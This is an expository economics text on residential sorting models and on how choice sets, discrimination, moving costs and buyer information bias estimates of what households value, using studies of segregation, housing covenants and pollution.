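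## Sorting models: choosing among whole neighbourhoods

A sorting model starts from the households, whereas most of the housing studies so far started from a price schedule and used it to infer what buyers value. The model describes how each household chooses among a list of places, then solves for the rents at which the number of households choosing each place equals the number of homes there. As Murphy describes the usual contrast, a hedonic regression has price on the left-hand side of the equation, and a choice model has quantity.

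Sorting models grew out of the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that people "vote with their feet" by moving to towns whose public services suit them. *The New Economics of Equilibrium Sorting* (Kuminoff, Smith and Timmins, 2010) reviews these models. A price regression can estimate how much current residents value slightly cleaner air. If a city cleaned up a whole district, a sorting model could also predict who would move, what would happen to rents there and elsewhere, and how the new residents would change the place. Sorting models require more assumptions than price regressions.

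### What each household compares

In a typical sorting model, the value of neighbourhood j to household i is:

U(i, j) = b(i) × x(j) − a(i) × p(j) + q(j) + e(i, j)

Here x(j) is a measured attribute, such as school test scores, and p(j) is the rent. The weights b(i) and a(i) are the household's tastes. Unobserved quality, q(j), is the part of a place's appeal that is the same for every household but missing from the data, such as handsome streets. The last term, e(i, j), is a personal shock, such as having a sister nearby.

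The simple random utility model assumes that everything unobserved is unrelated to the measured attributes. Separating unobserved quality, q, from personal shocks, e, relaxes this assumption. The shocks still follow the distribution behind the logit rule, but q can be related to rent in any way.

Suppose Hillside and Valley have 100 homes each, 200 households share the same tastes, and each $100 of monthly rent lowers a place's value by 0.1. Apart from rent, Hillside is worth 1 unit more than Valley. At equal rents, 73% of households would choose Hillside, which is 146 households for 100 homes. Hillside's rent therefore rises until only half of them choose it. That happens when Hillside costs $1,000 a month more, which cancels its extra unit of value. If the city plants trees in Hillside that are worth another 0.5 units, the rent difference grows to $1,500.

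### Working back from shares to tastes

The analyst has to reverse this calculation, starting from where people live and what they pay. Let a and b be the average weights, so that a place's average appeal is:

δ(j) = b × x(j) − a × p(j) + q(j)

If everyone has the same weights, the logit rule implies:

log(share choosing j / share choosing k) = δ(j) − δ(k)

If 30% of households choose one neighbourhood and 20% choose another, the first has log(1.5), or about 0.41, more appeal. That gap includes any difference in unobserved quality, even though the analyst has no data on it.

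When tastes differ there is no such simple formula, but Berry (1994) showed in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation* that the same inversion still works, because for a given spread of tastes only one set of average appeals reproduces the observed shares. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes computed that set in their 1995 study of the car market. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the appeals, predicts the shares, raises the appeal of each option whose predicted share is too low, lowers it where the share is too high, and repeats until the shares match. Records of individual households help estimate the spread of tastes, for instance by showing that families with children choose places with good schools more often than other households do.

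The analyst then regresses the average appeals on rent and the measured attributes. The coefficients are estimates of the average weights, and the residual is the estimate of q.

### Why rent needs an instrument

An ordinary regression would go wrong at this last step. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same measured attributes and attract equal shares of people, but rent is $1,000 a month in one and $2,000 in the other. Equal shares mean equal average appeal, so a naive analyst would conclude that people don't care about rent.

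If the true sensitivity to rent is 0.1, the extra rent lowers the more expensive place's appeal by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. Its appeal is no lower than the other's, so it must have 1 unit more unobserved quality. This is omitted-variable bias again, and it is hard to avoid here because market clearing links rent to quality, as it did in Hillside.

The error carries over to every other valuation, because the analyst converts each one to dollars by dividing by the estimated sensitivity to rent. If a better school is worth 0.05 units, families would pay $50 a month for it at the true sensitivity of 0.1. An analyst who estimates a sensitivity of 0.05 reports $100, and one who estimates zero gets no finite answer. The estimated sensitivity can even have the wrong sign, so that people seem to like paying more.

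An instrument has to shift rent without being related to unobserved quality. Suppose two neighbourhoods are equally attractive apart from rent, but steep ground limits one to 61 homes while the other has 100. Rent is $500 a month higher in the smaller one. The natural logarithm of 61/100 is about −0.5, so $500 of rent lowers appeal by 0.5, which is the correct 0.1 for each $100. But if people like living on a hill, the rent there will be even higher and the estimated sensitivity to rent will be too low.

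Economists more often use the attributes of competing places as instruments. A neighbourhood with many attractive alternatives has lower rents than an identical one without them, and housing several miles away probably has little direct effect on the neighbourhood's appeal.

### Schools and neighbours at a boundary

Comparing homes on either side of a school boundary is another way to deal with unobserved quality, provided the analyst also accounts for the richer neighbours who gather on the side with the better school. *A Unified Framework for Measuring Preferences for Schools and Neighborhoods* (Bayer, Ferreira and McMillan, 2007) builds this comparison into a sorting model. It uses confidential 1990 census records that identify the block where each household lived in the San Francisco Bay Area.

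They began with price regressions for homes within a fifth of a mile of a boundary. The table shows roughly how much more people paid per month for a home when its school's test scores were one standard deviation higher.

| | Without controls for neighbours | With controls for neighbours' income, education and race |
|---|---|---|
| No boundary comparison | $124 | $35 |
| Boundary comparison | $33 | $17 |

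With both corrections, buyers paid less than 1% more for a house when test scores were 5% higher, compared with 2.5% in Black's study of the Boston suburbs. The boundary comparison also reduced the amount people seemed to pay to have 10 percentage points more college graduates nearby, from about $22 a month to $9. Much of the original premium had reflected other advantages of the places where graduates live.

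The full sorting model gave an average valuation of schools of about $20 a month, close to the $17 from the price regression. For race, the price regression with the boundary comparison showed no discount on homes in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, but in the sorting model the average household would have paid about $10 a month to avoid a 10-percentage-point rise in the Black share of residents.

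Both results can be right. Suppose 90 households would each pay $10 a month extra to live in district A, and ten would each pay $10 extra to live in district B. If A has 90 homes and B has ten, they can all live where they prefer at equal rents. On average, the households would pay $8 a month more to live in A, but a regression would detect no difference in price. A sorting model also uses the fact that the two groups chose different districts.

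### Amenities that residents create

Unlike clean air, neighbours are an attribute that people choosing where to live supply themselves. Residents also vote on school budgets, crowd the roads and decide which shops survive through their spending. Anything that draws people to a place can therefore change it. Kuminoff, Smith and Timmins cite a simulation by Randall Walsh in which putting more land into public preserves reduced total open space in a metropolitan area because of how households and builders responded.

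Almagro and Domínguez-Iino (2025), in *Location Sorting and Endogenous Amenities*, studied this kind of feedback in Amsterdam, where overnight tourist stays rose from 8 million in 2008 to nearly 16 million in 2017. Short-term lets spread across the city and made up over 5% of its rental market, and over 20% in some central neighbourhoods. Tourist businesses multiplied almost everywhere. Nurseries declined in more than half of the neighbourhoods, with a median fall of 32%.

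In the model, landlords choose between tenants and tourists, and businesses open where they expect customers. Each type of household has its own weights on six amenities, including restaurants, bars and nurseries. Households without children valued restaurants most, those with children valued nurseries most, and the richest and most educated households disliked tourist businesses. Tourism raised rents, which hurt all residents. The new businesses partly offset this harm for younger residents, whose tastes are closest to those of tourists, but added to it for older residents.

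A single quality score for each neighbourhood would have hidden this difference, which also matters for inequality. When Almagro and Domínguez-Iino let tastes differ, households sorted more sharply, but the welfare gap between groups could shrink. Groups that want different things stop bidding for the same homes, and each gets more of the businesses it likes.

They also accounted for how rarely people move. Moving is expensive, and residents lose their ties to a place when they leave. An analyst who ignored this might conclude that a family likes a street that has become worse, when the family has stayed only because it can't afford to move.

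### Separating a taste for neighbours from everything else

American neighbourhoods could be segregated because people care about their neighbours' race, or because groups differ in the amenities they want and can afford. Davis, Gregory and Hartley (2023, revised 2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Preferences over the Racial Composition of Neighborhoods*. They used credit records to track where people lived in 197 metropolitan areas from 1999 to 2019, and divided households into 54 types by age, race, credit score and whether they had a mortgage.

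Davis and colleagues' instrument combines terrain with the racial make-up of the whole metropolitan area. Nationally, Black households are more likely than White ones to live on flat ground rather than hills. A flat neighbourhood in a metropolitan area with many Black residents should therefore have a higher Black share than an equally flat one in an area with few, even if their amenities are the same. They control for the terrain itself, so it doesn't matter if people like hills.

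They do have to assume that groups did not choose metropolitan areas for unobserved advantages specific to the kind of terrain where that group tends to live. They argue that Black families who left the rural South between 1910 and 1970 mostly chose cities for jobs, railway connections and relatives already there. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

They tested the method on 200 simulated metropolitan areas, with household tastes they had set themselves. For one type of household, the true weight on the Black share was 0.5. An ordinary regression gave 1.8 on average, and the instrument gave 0.49. When households also cared about one another's favourite amenities, the instrument still gave 0.49, but the ordinary regression gave −1.4, wrongly suggesting that this type of household disliked Black neighbours.

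In the real data, many types of household strongly preferred neighbours of their own race. A rise of 10 percentage points in a neighbourhood's Black share made older White homeowners with high credit scores about a third less likely to live there (a fall of about 0.4 in the log probability of choosing it). The estimates for the Black share hardly changed when Davis and colleagues controlled for the share of low-income residents. But these estimates include people's reactions to any amenity that changes in response to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, so they don't measure attitudes to race alone.

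The credit records don't include race, so Davis and colleagues inferred it from the census block where each household first appeared. They show that errors in this step make own-race preferences look weaker than they are. They also took the sensitivity to rent from an earlier study because it is unusually hard to estimate. Doubling or halving that sensitivity barely changed the estimated weights on race, but it would change any dollar value based on them.

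### The same tastes can lead to different cities

When residents create the amenities, a city can settle into more than one pattern, which economists call multiple equilibria. Suppose 100 Blues and 100 Greens live in two neighbourhoods, East and West, with 100 homes each. People care only about having neighbours from their own group, and they value a neighbourhood with only their group 3 units more than one with none of it.

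An even mix is one equilibrium, since both neighbourhoods then look the same to everyone. If 93% of East's residents are Blue and 7% of West's are, East is worth about 2.6 units more to a Blue. Under the logit rule, 93% of Blues will then choose East, so this pattern is also an equilibrium, as is its mirror image with most Blues in West.

The even mix is unstable. If East happens to become 55% Blue and everyone keeps choosing again, 57% of Blues will choose East in the next round, then 61%, 66% and 72%, until the share reaches 93%. If an all-own-group neighbourhood were worth only 1.5 units more, the even mix would be the only equilibrium and the city would return to it.

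An analyst can estimate tastes without knowing what other sorting patterns were possible, because each household responds to the neighbours it actually sees. Predicting the effect of a large policy is harder because the policy could lead to more than one equilibrium. Kuminoff and colleagues point out that the analyst may then need a rule for choosing among them. One rule is to start from today's neighbourhoods and let people adjust.

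Davis and colleagues simulated a 10% expansion of existing low-income housing developments, with new tenants who matched the racial mix of low-income households in the area. If nobody else moved, neighbourhoods would become more integrated. Once other households had moved in response, every simulated metropolitan area was much more segregated than at the start. With much weaker racial preferences, many areas became more integrated instead. The change could take decades if households assumed that the current mix would last, but typically took less than ten years if they expected the new pattern at once.

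The policy probably isn't responsible for most of that segregation, because the model implies that today's neighbourhoods are already unstable. But these neighbourhoods have often kept their character for years, so the estimated preferences could be too strong.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Economists have become more sceptical of such models, partly because different formulas for people's preferences lead to different estimates of who gains and loses. Kuminoff, Smith and Timmins reply that newer methods use data and economic theory to determine more of the formula, whereas earlier researchers often chose one that was easy to compute. They accept that researchers must still make some judgements. Valuing a small change with a price regression requires fewer of these, but valuing a large change requires an assumed demand curve even with a price regression.

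Instruments can also be too weak to produce useful estimates. When Davis and colleagues made their simulated metropolitan areas more alike, the instrument varied less. The estimates still averaged 0.49 for a true value of 0.5, but their standard deviation rose from 0.15 to 0.35. With that much spread, about one study in twelve would get the wrong sign. The ordinary regression gave 1.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so it would look far more reliable despite being badly wrong.

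In the real data, the F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 19 for the Black share and 88 for the Hispanic share. Economists often treat values below 10 as a sign of a weak instrument. A strong instrument can still be invalid, and the simulations can't rule this out because Davis and colleagues built them so that the key assumption held.

The assumed distribution of personal shocks causes a different problem. Suppose half of a city's households live in a suburb with good schools, a quarter in a similar suburb and a quarter in the centre. If the first suburb becomes unavailable, the plain logit model predicts that half of its residents would move to the other suburb and half to the centre, because those two places had equal shares. Most would probably want the other suburb.

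The shocks can also make welfare appear to rise when nothing in the city has changed. If the analyst lists a city's only neighbourhood as two identical halves, the model gives every household a second draw from the distribution of shocks. Each household's expected welfare then rises by log(2), or about 0.69 units. At a rent sensitivity of 0.1 for each $100, that is worth almost $700 a month.

The standard remedy is to let tastes differ. If some households care much more than others about schools, the model predicts that people who chose one good school district will mostly move to another, and it attributes less of their choices to personal shocks. But this works only if the analyst has data on the attributes that make places similar.

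### Reading hidden attributes from text and pictures

Product descriptions, reviews and photographs contain some of the missing information. In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) used neural networks to turn them into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar items. They reduced each list to a few numbers and used these as attributes in a choice model.

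The researchers tested the method on 9,265 people, who each chose one of ten books and then made a second choice with that book removed. They randomized the prices, so they didn't need an instrument, and estimated the models from the first choices alone. The table shows three of the second choices of people who first picked *Dopamine Detox*, a self-help book.

| Second choice | Actual | Plain logit | Model with listed attributes | Model with reviews |
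|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35% | 14% | 22% | 27% |
| *The Art of Letting Go* (self-help) | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 11% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

Plain logit overestimated how many readers would switch to a popular mystery. Across all the books, a model with listed attributes such as length and publication year had a typical error about 12% lower than plain logit's, and the model with reviews had one 23% lower. Even the model with reviews underestimated how many people would stay with self-help, and it failed to identify the closest substitutes for one of the fantasy novels. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody spent any money.

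Embeddings are only rough substitutes for the attributes that people care about. In *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, Christensen and Compiani (2026) found that poor embeddings have little effect on the model, so its predictions move closer to those of plain logit. The model also fits the observed choices less well, and Christensen and Compiani use the pattern of misfit to correct the predictions. In the book data, the correction increased the number of books whose closest substitute was correctly identified from four to seven out of ten.

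These methods recover attributes on which tastes differ, which determine what people choose when their favourite is unavailable. Quality that appeals equally to everyone remains part of a product's average appeal and can still distort the estimated effect of price. When Compiani and colleagues applied their method to 40 product categories on Amazon, buyers in some categories appeared to prefer higher prices. The researchers suspected that prices had moved with hidden changes in demand, even though they had given every product its own average appeal.

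They also treat the link between embeddings and choices as a correlation. This is enough to predict what shoppers will do if a product disappears or its price changes, but not how shoppers would respond to a redesign, because a review that helps predict a choice may not describe the feature the buyer wanted.

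## Options that were never open to the chooser

In the book experiment, everyone chose from the same ten titles, and the researchers knew which ten. Sorting models usually give every household in a city the full list of neighbourhoods. But a household's choice set, the options that were open to it and that it considered, may be much shorter. If the list includes places where a family could not have lived, the model will treat the family's absence from them as a matter of taste.

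Four things can shorten the list, and standard models cope with only some of them.

- Other people turn the family away. A landlord may ignore an inquiry because of the sender's name. Standard models leave this out.
- The family doesn't know about a place, or never thinks of looking there. Standard models leave this out too, because they assume that every household compares every option.
- Moving costs too much. An analyst who knows where each household started can add the cost of leaving to the model, as Almagro and Domínguez-Iino did for Amsterdam.
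- The family can't afford the rent. Standard models handle most of this. A common formula values the logarithm of the income left after rent, which falls without limit as the rent approaches the family's whole income, so the model never puts anyone in a home that costs more than they earn. It doesn't cover a family that could pay the rent each month but can't raise the deposit.

### How exclusion comes to look like dislike

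Suppose a city has two areas with equal rents, and for one group of households the area with cleaner air is worth 1 unit more. If they could all choose freely, 73% of them would live in the cleaner area under the logit rule. But landlords there accept only 40% of the group, regardless of how much each household values clean air. The rest have to live in the other area, whatever their preferences.

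share living in clean air = 0.4 × 0.7311 = 0.2924

estimated taste = log(0.2924 / 0.7076) = −0.88

An analyst who assumes these households could choose freely gets the sign of their preference wrong. If each $100 of monthly rent lowers a place's value to them by 0.1, they would pay $1,000 a month more to live in the cleaner area, but the analyst concludes that they would need a discount of about $880 a month to live there.

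| Share of the group that landlords accept | Share living in clean air | Estimated taste (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | +1.00 |
| 80% | 58% | +0.34 |
| 68% | 50% | about 0 |
| 40% | 29% | −0.88 |
| 20% | 15% | −1.76 |

A stronger taste for clean air would not correct the error. If landlords accept 40% of the group, at most 40% can live in the cleaner area, so the estimate cannot exceed log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41.

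In a city with hundreds of neighbourhoods, exclusion acts much like an omitted attribute. If a neighbourhood turns away 60% of a group, and refusals in different places are unrelated, its apparent appeal to that group falls by 0.92 units, because 40% are still admitted and the natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92. The model's term for unobserved quality can't account for this drop, because it has the same value for every household, including those that don't face exclusion.

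The direction of the bias depends on which places are closed. Almagro and Sood (2026), in *Choices or Constraints?*, show that if the places open to a group have less of some attribute than the city as a whole, the group will seem to like that attribute less than it does. If those places have more of it, the group will seem to like it more than it does. In their simulations, the error grew with the share of neighbourhoods closed to minority households.

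Price regressions have a similar problem. If sellers keep a buyer from getting as much clean air as she would choose at market prices, the slope of price with respect to air quality at her house understates what she would pay for slightly cleaner air.

### Writing to landlords under different names

Sales records and addresses show where people ended up but don't show who turned them away. *The Damages and Distortions from Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market* (Christensen and Timmins, 2021, revised 2023) measured exclusion with an experiment. A bot answered every advertisement for a three-bedroom, two-bathroom home on a major rental website in Atlanta, Houston, Philadelphia, Cleveland and San Jose. Each advertiser received three inquiries, on different days and in random order, from invented renters whose names suggested they were White, Black or Hispanic. An inquiry succeeded if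 the advertiser replied within a week that the home was available.

Inquiries sent under white names received positive responses 43.4% of the time. Those sent under minority names received them 3.6 percentage points less often, a relative difference of 8.3%. For homes listed for less than three days, the gap was 44%. The gap also seemed wider where schools were better and the air was cleaner, although Christensen and Timmins had not designed the experiment to test this reliably.

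They then built these results into a sorting model. They used the replies to predict the chance that a renter from each group would succeed in each census tract. For every renter in a large commercial database of recent movers, they simulated many possible choice sets, including each tract with its predicted probability. They applied the logit rule to each set, averaged the results, and looked for the tastes that made the renters' actual moves most likely.

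Using those tastes, they calculated what simulated Black and Hispanic renters would gain if landlords replied to them as often as to White renters, with incomes and preferences unchanged. On average, discrimination cost Black renters the equivalent of 4.4% of annual income and Hispanic renters 3.5%. Some renters lost more than 15%, which raised these averages above the medians of 3.2% and 1.5%. Black renters with incomes above $100,000 lost about 7%, because without discrimination they would have spent more on the kind of neighbourhood where landlords were least likely to reply.

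These losses are large for an 8% gap in replies, and the logit formula probably accounts for much of them. It gives each renter a separate random taste for every tract, so a shorter list always lowers expected welfare, just as splitting one neighbourhood in two seemed to raise it. If Black renters lost a random tenth of all tracts, with no link to schools or air quality, the model's own estimates imply a loss of 4 to 5% of income for a renter who spends 40% of income on rent. The model also treats one failed inquiry as the loss of a whole tract, though a renter could write to another landlord there. But the experiment covered only the first contact. Landlords can also discriminate at a viewing, in a credit check or over the terms of a lease, so Christensen and Timmins think their figures are more likely to be too low.

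Their test for bias in estimates of tastes gave a weaker result. They estimated willingness to pay for four amenities twice, once with the simulated choice sets and once as if every tract had been open to everyone. Assuming free choice understated how much Black and Hispanic renters would pay for nearby cafes, relative to White renters. The differences for schools, murders and toxic pollution were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows clearly that landlords restricted renters' options, but much less clearly how far this distorts estimates of what renters value.

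### Minneapolis in 1940

Stronger restrictions should cause larger errors. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American property deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred particular racial, religious or ethnic groups from buying or renting the home. Courts enforced them until 1948. Almagro and Sood matched about 165,000 households in the 1940 census to some 3,000 housing developments in the Minneapolis area, and used a record of every covenant in the county.

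Developers did not place covenants at random, so Almagro and Sood needed an instrument. The city was spreading over farmland just as covenants were becoming popular, and developments near its edge were more likely to have them. Almagro and Sood assume that luck decided which land along the edge a developer could buy. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Is Housing So Segregated?*, Almagro gives the example of a farmer who died or ran into financial trouble. Using this instrument, they estimate that covenanting a whole neighbourhood lowered the probability that a household there was non-White by 10 percentage points, and the probability that it had immigrated from eastern or southern Europe by 2.8 points.

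The model covers both sides of the market to separate exclusion from taste. A developer admits a household with a probability that depends on the household's group, the rent and the covenants. The household then picks its favourite among the neighbourhoods that would admit it. Even after accounting for rents and covenants, the model implies that the average neighbourhood was 8 percentage points less likely to be open to a minority household, a category that included the European immigrants.

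When Almagro and Sood ignored these differences in access, their estimate of the effect of rent on non-minority households' choices was 11.7% too large. Although these households were the favoured group, they were less likely to gain admission to expensive neighbourhoods than to cheaper ones, probably because some of them could not raise the money. A model that leaves out this limit treats their absence from expensive neighbourhoods as a choice, and so overstates how sensitive they were to rent.

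Almagro and Sood then simulated the city without restrictions. Segregation, measured by a standard index of how unevenly groups are spread, fell by 16%. When they also removed households' distaste for minority neighbours, the total fall was 71%. Restrictions account for 16 points of that fall and distaste for the other 55, or about three-quarters. Almagro and Sood conclude that preferences explain three-quarters of the segregation observed in 1940, but the figures support that share only for the fall. Of all segregation, distaste accounts for 55% and restrictions for 16%. The other 29% remains when both are removed, presumably because the groups differed in income and in their other preferences.

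Removing distaste first and restrictions second might have changed that division. In the interview, Almagro gave preliminary figures of one-third for restrictions and two-thirds for preferences. Almagro and Sood say the simulations may also understate the role of preferences because they don't let people react to the new mix of neighbours.

Li (2021), in *Housing Market Channels of Segregation*, gives restrictions a larger role, attributing to them about half of the segregation between Black and White families in large American cities in 1940. Li's method relies on the logit rule, under which the odds of choosing one place over another don't depend on what other places are available. This property led to poor predictions in the example of the suburb that became unavailable, but here it lets Li ignore neighbourhoods that may have been closed to Black families and estimate their tastes only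 from neighbourhoods where some of them already lived. The estimates use changes in prices and racial mix caused by the arrival of rural migrants.

Li still had to predict how many Black families would have chosen all-White neighbourhoods. Black and White families tended to value the same local amenities where both lived, so Li used White demand to estimate how appealing Black families would have found neighbourhoods where only White families lived. The two studies cover different cities and groups and measure segregation differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But estimates of what people would have done without restrictions depend heavily on how the analyst predicts the choices they could not make.

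### Did covenants affect only access?

Almagro and Sood can distinguish exclusion from taste only if covenants changed where people could live but not how much they liked a place, given its rent and current residents. There are good reasons to doubt this. Developers advertised their covenants, and White buyers may have paid for a promise about future neighbours, which the current mix of residents doesn't capture. From 1938, the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, also favoured loans in covenanted developments.

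Sood and Ehrman-Solberg (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination*, compared covenanted neighbourhoods in that county that builders completed before and after the Supreme Court made covenants unenforceable in 1948. Where the share of houses built under enforceable covenants was 34 percentage points higher, new houses were about 3% larger, and house values in the twenty-first century were 3.1 to 4.4% higher. Planners also put highways farther from those neighbourhoods, but too late to affect anyone's choice in 1940.

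Almagro and Sood measure housing quality by lot size, which would miss a bigger house on the same lot, and larger houses could have affected choices in 1940. If covenanted neighbourhoods were better in ways that everyone liked, the model understates how strongly covenants kept minorities out. If covenants appealed especially to White buyers, the model counts some of that taste as easier access and overstates the effect of removing restrictions. Almagro and Sood found that covenanted neighbourhoods were more open to non-minority households, and part of that effect may be taste. The evidence doesn't show which error is larger.

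### Help with the search in Seattle

Most poor American families with housing vouchers, which pay part of their rent, live in neighbourhoods where poor children rarely grow up to earn much more than their parents, even where better neighbourhoods nearby cost no more. A researcher using a sorting model would infer that these families care about something else, such as living near relatives. In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested this inference with 712 families in Seattle and the surrounding county.

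In the first trial, researchers randomly gave half of the families extra help to move to a "high-opportunity" area, meaning a census tract in roughly the top third for children's later incomes. Staff called navigators spent about six hours with each of these families. They helped with applications, explained bad credit records to landlords, found homes and paid some deposits and fees. Families in both groups could use their vouchers wherever they liked.

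Among families without the extra help, 15.4% moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 53.2% of those who received it. An analyst who treated the decision as a choice between two options open to everyone would use the logit formula to infer a taste for high-opportunity areas of −1.70 in the first group and +0.13 in the second. Because Bergman and colleagues assigned the help at random, the two groups should have started with the same tastes on average.

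A second trial separated the kinds of help.

| Help offered | Share moving to a high-opportunity area |
|---|---|
| None beyond the voucher | 12.5% |
| Information and money | 21.4% |
| Information, money and limited help with the search | 26.3% |
| Full help | 53.3% |

The effect of information and money was much smaller than that of full help and was not statistically significant, though the margin of error includes an increase of about 20 points. A lack of information and money therefore can't explain most of the original pattern. In interviews, parents described repeated rejections over their credit and said they had little time to search. Many already knew which areas were better but did not expect any landlord there to accept them.

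The navigators may also have changed what some families wanted. In the first trial, 31% of the helped families who moved to high-opportunity areas said the programme had made them keener to do so. Three years later, 58.6% of the helped families lived in such areas, against 22.4% of the others, but this is weak evidence of preference because moving again is expensive. Better evidence comes from a survey after the move, in which 64.2% of the helped families were very satisfied with their new neighbourhood, compared with 45.5% of the others. The original choices probably reflected mostly obstacles, at least for the third or more of families whose destination changed.

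### When leaving is expensive

Moving costs bias the estimates when those costs depend on the destination, as they do when someone has to leave family and friends to live in another city.

Suppose two cities differ only in their air, and clean air is worth $8,000 a year to everyone. If moving were free, rents would have to be $8,000 a year higher in the clean city, or everybody would want to live in the same place. Now suppose leaving one's home city is as bad as losing $6,000 a year. People in the smoky city will move only if rents in the clean city are less than $2,000 higher, and people in the clean city will move only if they are more than $14,000 higher. At any difference in between, everyone stays where they are. If the clean city is growing by attracting people from the smoky one, the difference is at most $2,000, and an analyst who takes it as the value of clean air will report a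 quarter of the true figure or less.

Bayer, Keohane and Timmins (2009), in *Migration and hedonic valuation*, made this argument about wages as well as house prices, since higher wages can also compensate people for dirty air. To address the problem, they modeled each household's choice of location directly, using air quality in American metropolitan areas in 1990 and 2000. This approach treats a costly move as an option that people could have taken and didn't, so it requires data on where they started. It would not correct for cities that had barred them from moving there.

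### What an analyst can learn without knowing the list

Most analysts can't run an experiment on landlords or find a complete record of covenants, and they can't separate taste from access using only the observed shares. In the example with two areas, 29% of the group lived in clean air. That would also happen if landlords accepted everyone in the group and the group disliked the clean area, or if landlords accepted about 58% of the group and the group was indifferent between the areas.

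Changes in rent provide a little more information. Suppose the rent in the cleaner area falls by $1,000 a month. Of the 40% whom landlords accept, 88% now choose to live there, so the share of the whole group rises only from 29% to 35%. An analyst who assumes free choice concludes that these households care little about rent, and estimates their sensitivity at about 0.03 for each $100 when it is 0.1. After another $1,000 cut, she predicts a share of 42%, but the actual share is 38%. This gap is a sign that something is limiting the group's choices, but it is small, appears only after very large changes in rent, and could have other causes, such as differences in taste within the group.

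Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) look for asymmetries in how people respond to prices, as Christensen and Timmins explain. If everyone compares both areas, only the difference in rent matters, so a $100 increase in one area should shift as many people as a $100 cut in the other. But if tenants look around only when their own rent goes up, the increase will shift more people than the cut. The size of the asymmetry helps the analyst estimate how many people were paying attention. This method would not detect the landlords in the example, who accept 40% of the group at any rent, because the rent increase and the rent cut would still have equal effects.

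Another approach is to find something that changes people's options but not their tastes. Advertising can do this if it draws attention to a product without making it more enjoyable. Christensen and Timmins also cite a study by Gaynor, Propper and Seiler of an English health service reform that gave patients a wider choice of hospital. Comparing choices before and after such a reform can show how people choose once the restriction is gone, provided the reform didn't also change the hospitals.

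Barseghyan and co-authors (2021) assume much less, only that each person's choice set contains at least a certain number of options. They don't specify which options or how these relate to the person's tastes. They therefore get a range of possible tastes instead of a single estimate, and such a range can be wide. Suppose an analyst of the two areas knows that landlords accept at least 30% of the group, and that acceptance is unrelated to taste. The group's taste for the cleaner area could then be anywhere from −0.88 to +3.65, so she can't even tell whether they like clean air. If she sent landlords 400 inquiries on the group's behalf and they accepted 40%, she would know the acceptance rate to within about five percentage points, and the range would shrink to between +0.6 and +1.6.

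## From willingness to pay to what a person values

Suppose an analyst has solved all these problems. She has data on every attribute that buyers saw, she knows which homes were open to them, and her estimate of what they would pay for cleaner air is exactly right. To treat that estimate as what clean air is worth to them, she still has to assume that they knew how clean the air was, that they were paying only for today's air, that a dollar matters equally to all of them, and that people choose what is good for them.

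### What the buyer believed

In 1987 American Airlines opened a hub at Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina, and the number of flights roughly doubled. A group of 125 homeowners sued over the noise and won a $1.8 million settlement. People who later bought homes nearby could easily miss the noise, because it came and went through the day, woods hid the airport, and estate agents reportedly showed houses during quiet hours. Hoping to avoid more lawsuits, the airport authority used a new state law to require sellers, starting in April 1997, to warn buyers about the noise.

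Buyers could already have learned about the noise by visiting at different times or phoning the airport, but Pope (2008), *Buyer information and the hedonic*, found that the warning lowered the prices of the noisiest houses by 2.9%. It would have had no effect if buyers had been as well informed as Rosen's theory assumes. According to Pope's thesis, *Limited Attention, Asymmetric Information, and the Hedonic Model* (2006), noise was already lowering prices by about 4% before the warning, and an analyst who used only sales from that period would have underestimated what buyers would pay for quiet by about 36%. A similar warning about flood zones in the same county lowered prices in those zones by about 4%.

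Prices after a warning may not be right either, because an official notice could make buyers expect more noise than there is. Pope thought this effect was small.

Sometimes nobody knows the true risk. Between 1997 and 2002, doctors diagnosed acute leukaemia in 16 children from Churchill County, Nevada, where Luber, Blount and colleagues would have expected fewer than two cases. The economist Lucas Davis estimated in 2004 that house prices there fell by about 16% relative to a neighbouring county at the height of the scare. To estimate what buyers would pay to avoid a given risk, he had to assume how much risk they thought they faced. He tried estimating this from the number of cases so far, from the number of newspaper articles, and with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate as evidence arrives. Bishop and colleagues report that the choice made little difference.

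The assumed level of risk can still greatly affect the estimate. If a family would pay $10,000 to avoid what it believes is a 1 in 1,000 chance of illness, it values avoiding a case at $10 million. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, an analyst who uses the true figure will estimate that value at $100 million.

Hausman and Stolper (2021) argue in *Inequality, information failures, and air pollution* that buyers probably underestimate pollution more often than they overestimate it. In 2016 only about 610 of more than 3,000 American counties had a federal monitor for fine particles, and about 140 had one for benzene and toluene. Regulators also tend to discover harms late. In 2008 new health evidence led them to cut the limit for lead in the air by 90%. House prices respond to such news. In *The Impact of Carcinogenic Risk Exposure on Housing Values*, van Binsbergen, Cocco and colleagues (2025)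 studied plants that had emitted chemicals regulators later reclassified as carcinogens. Houses within three miles of the plants lost 1 to 2% of their value relative to those farther away, and the effect was stronger where there were more news media.

Ignorance can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on whether buyers know less than the analyst or more. Suppose buyers would pay $1,000 to avoid each unit of pollution they know about. Near a refinery, they can smell ten units and don't know about another ten, so houses there sell for $10,000 less. An analyst who has recorded all 20 units will conclude that buyers would pay only $500 a unit. If her monitor detects only five units, her estimate will be $2,000. Buyers can also overestimate a danger, as when houses near a cleaned-up waste site still carry a stigma.

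Hausman and Stolper also showed that poorer households can end up with more hidden pollution even if everyone is equally ignorant of it. Poorer households buy cheaper homes near pollution they know about, and hidden pollution tends to be worse in the same places. In the refinery example, the discount compensates them for the ten units they can smell but not for the other ten. Data on toxic plants suggest that this happens. *Do Housing Prices Reflect Environmental Health Risks?* (Currie, Davis and colleagues, 2015) found that plants affected house prices mainly within half a mile but harmed infants' health up to a mile away.

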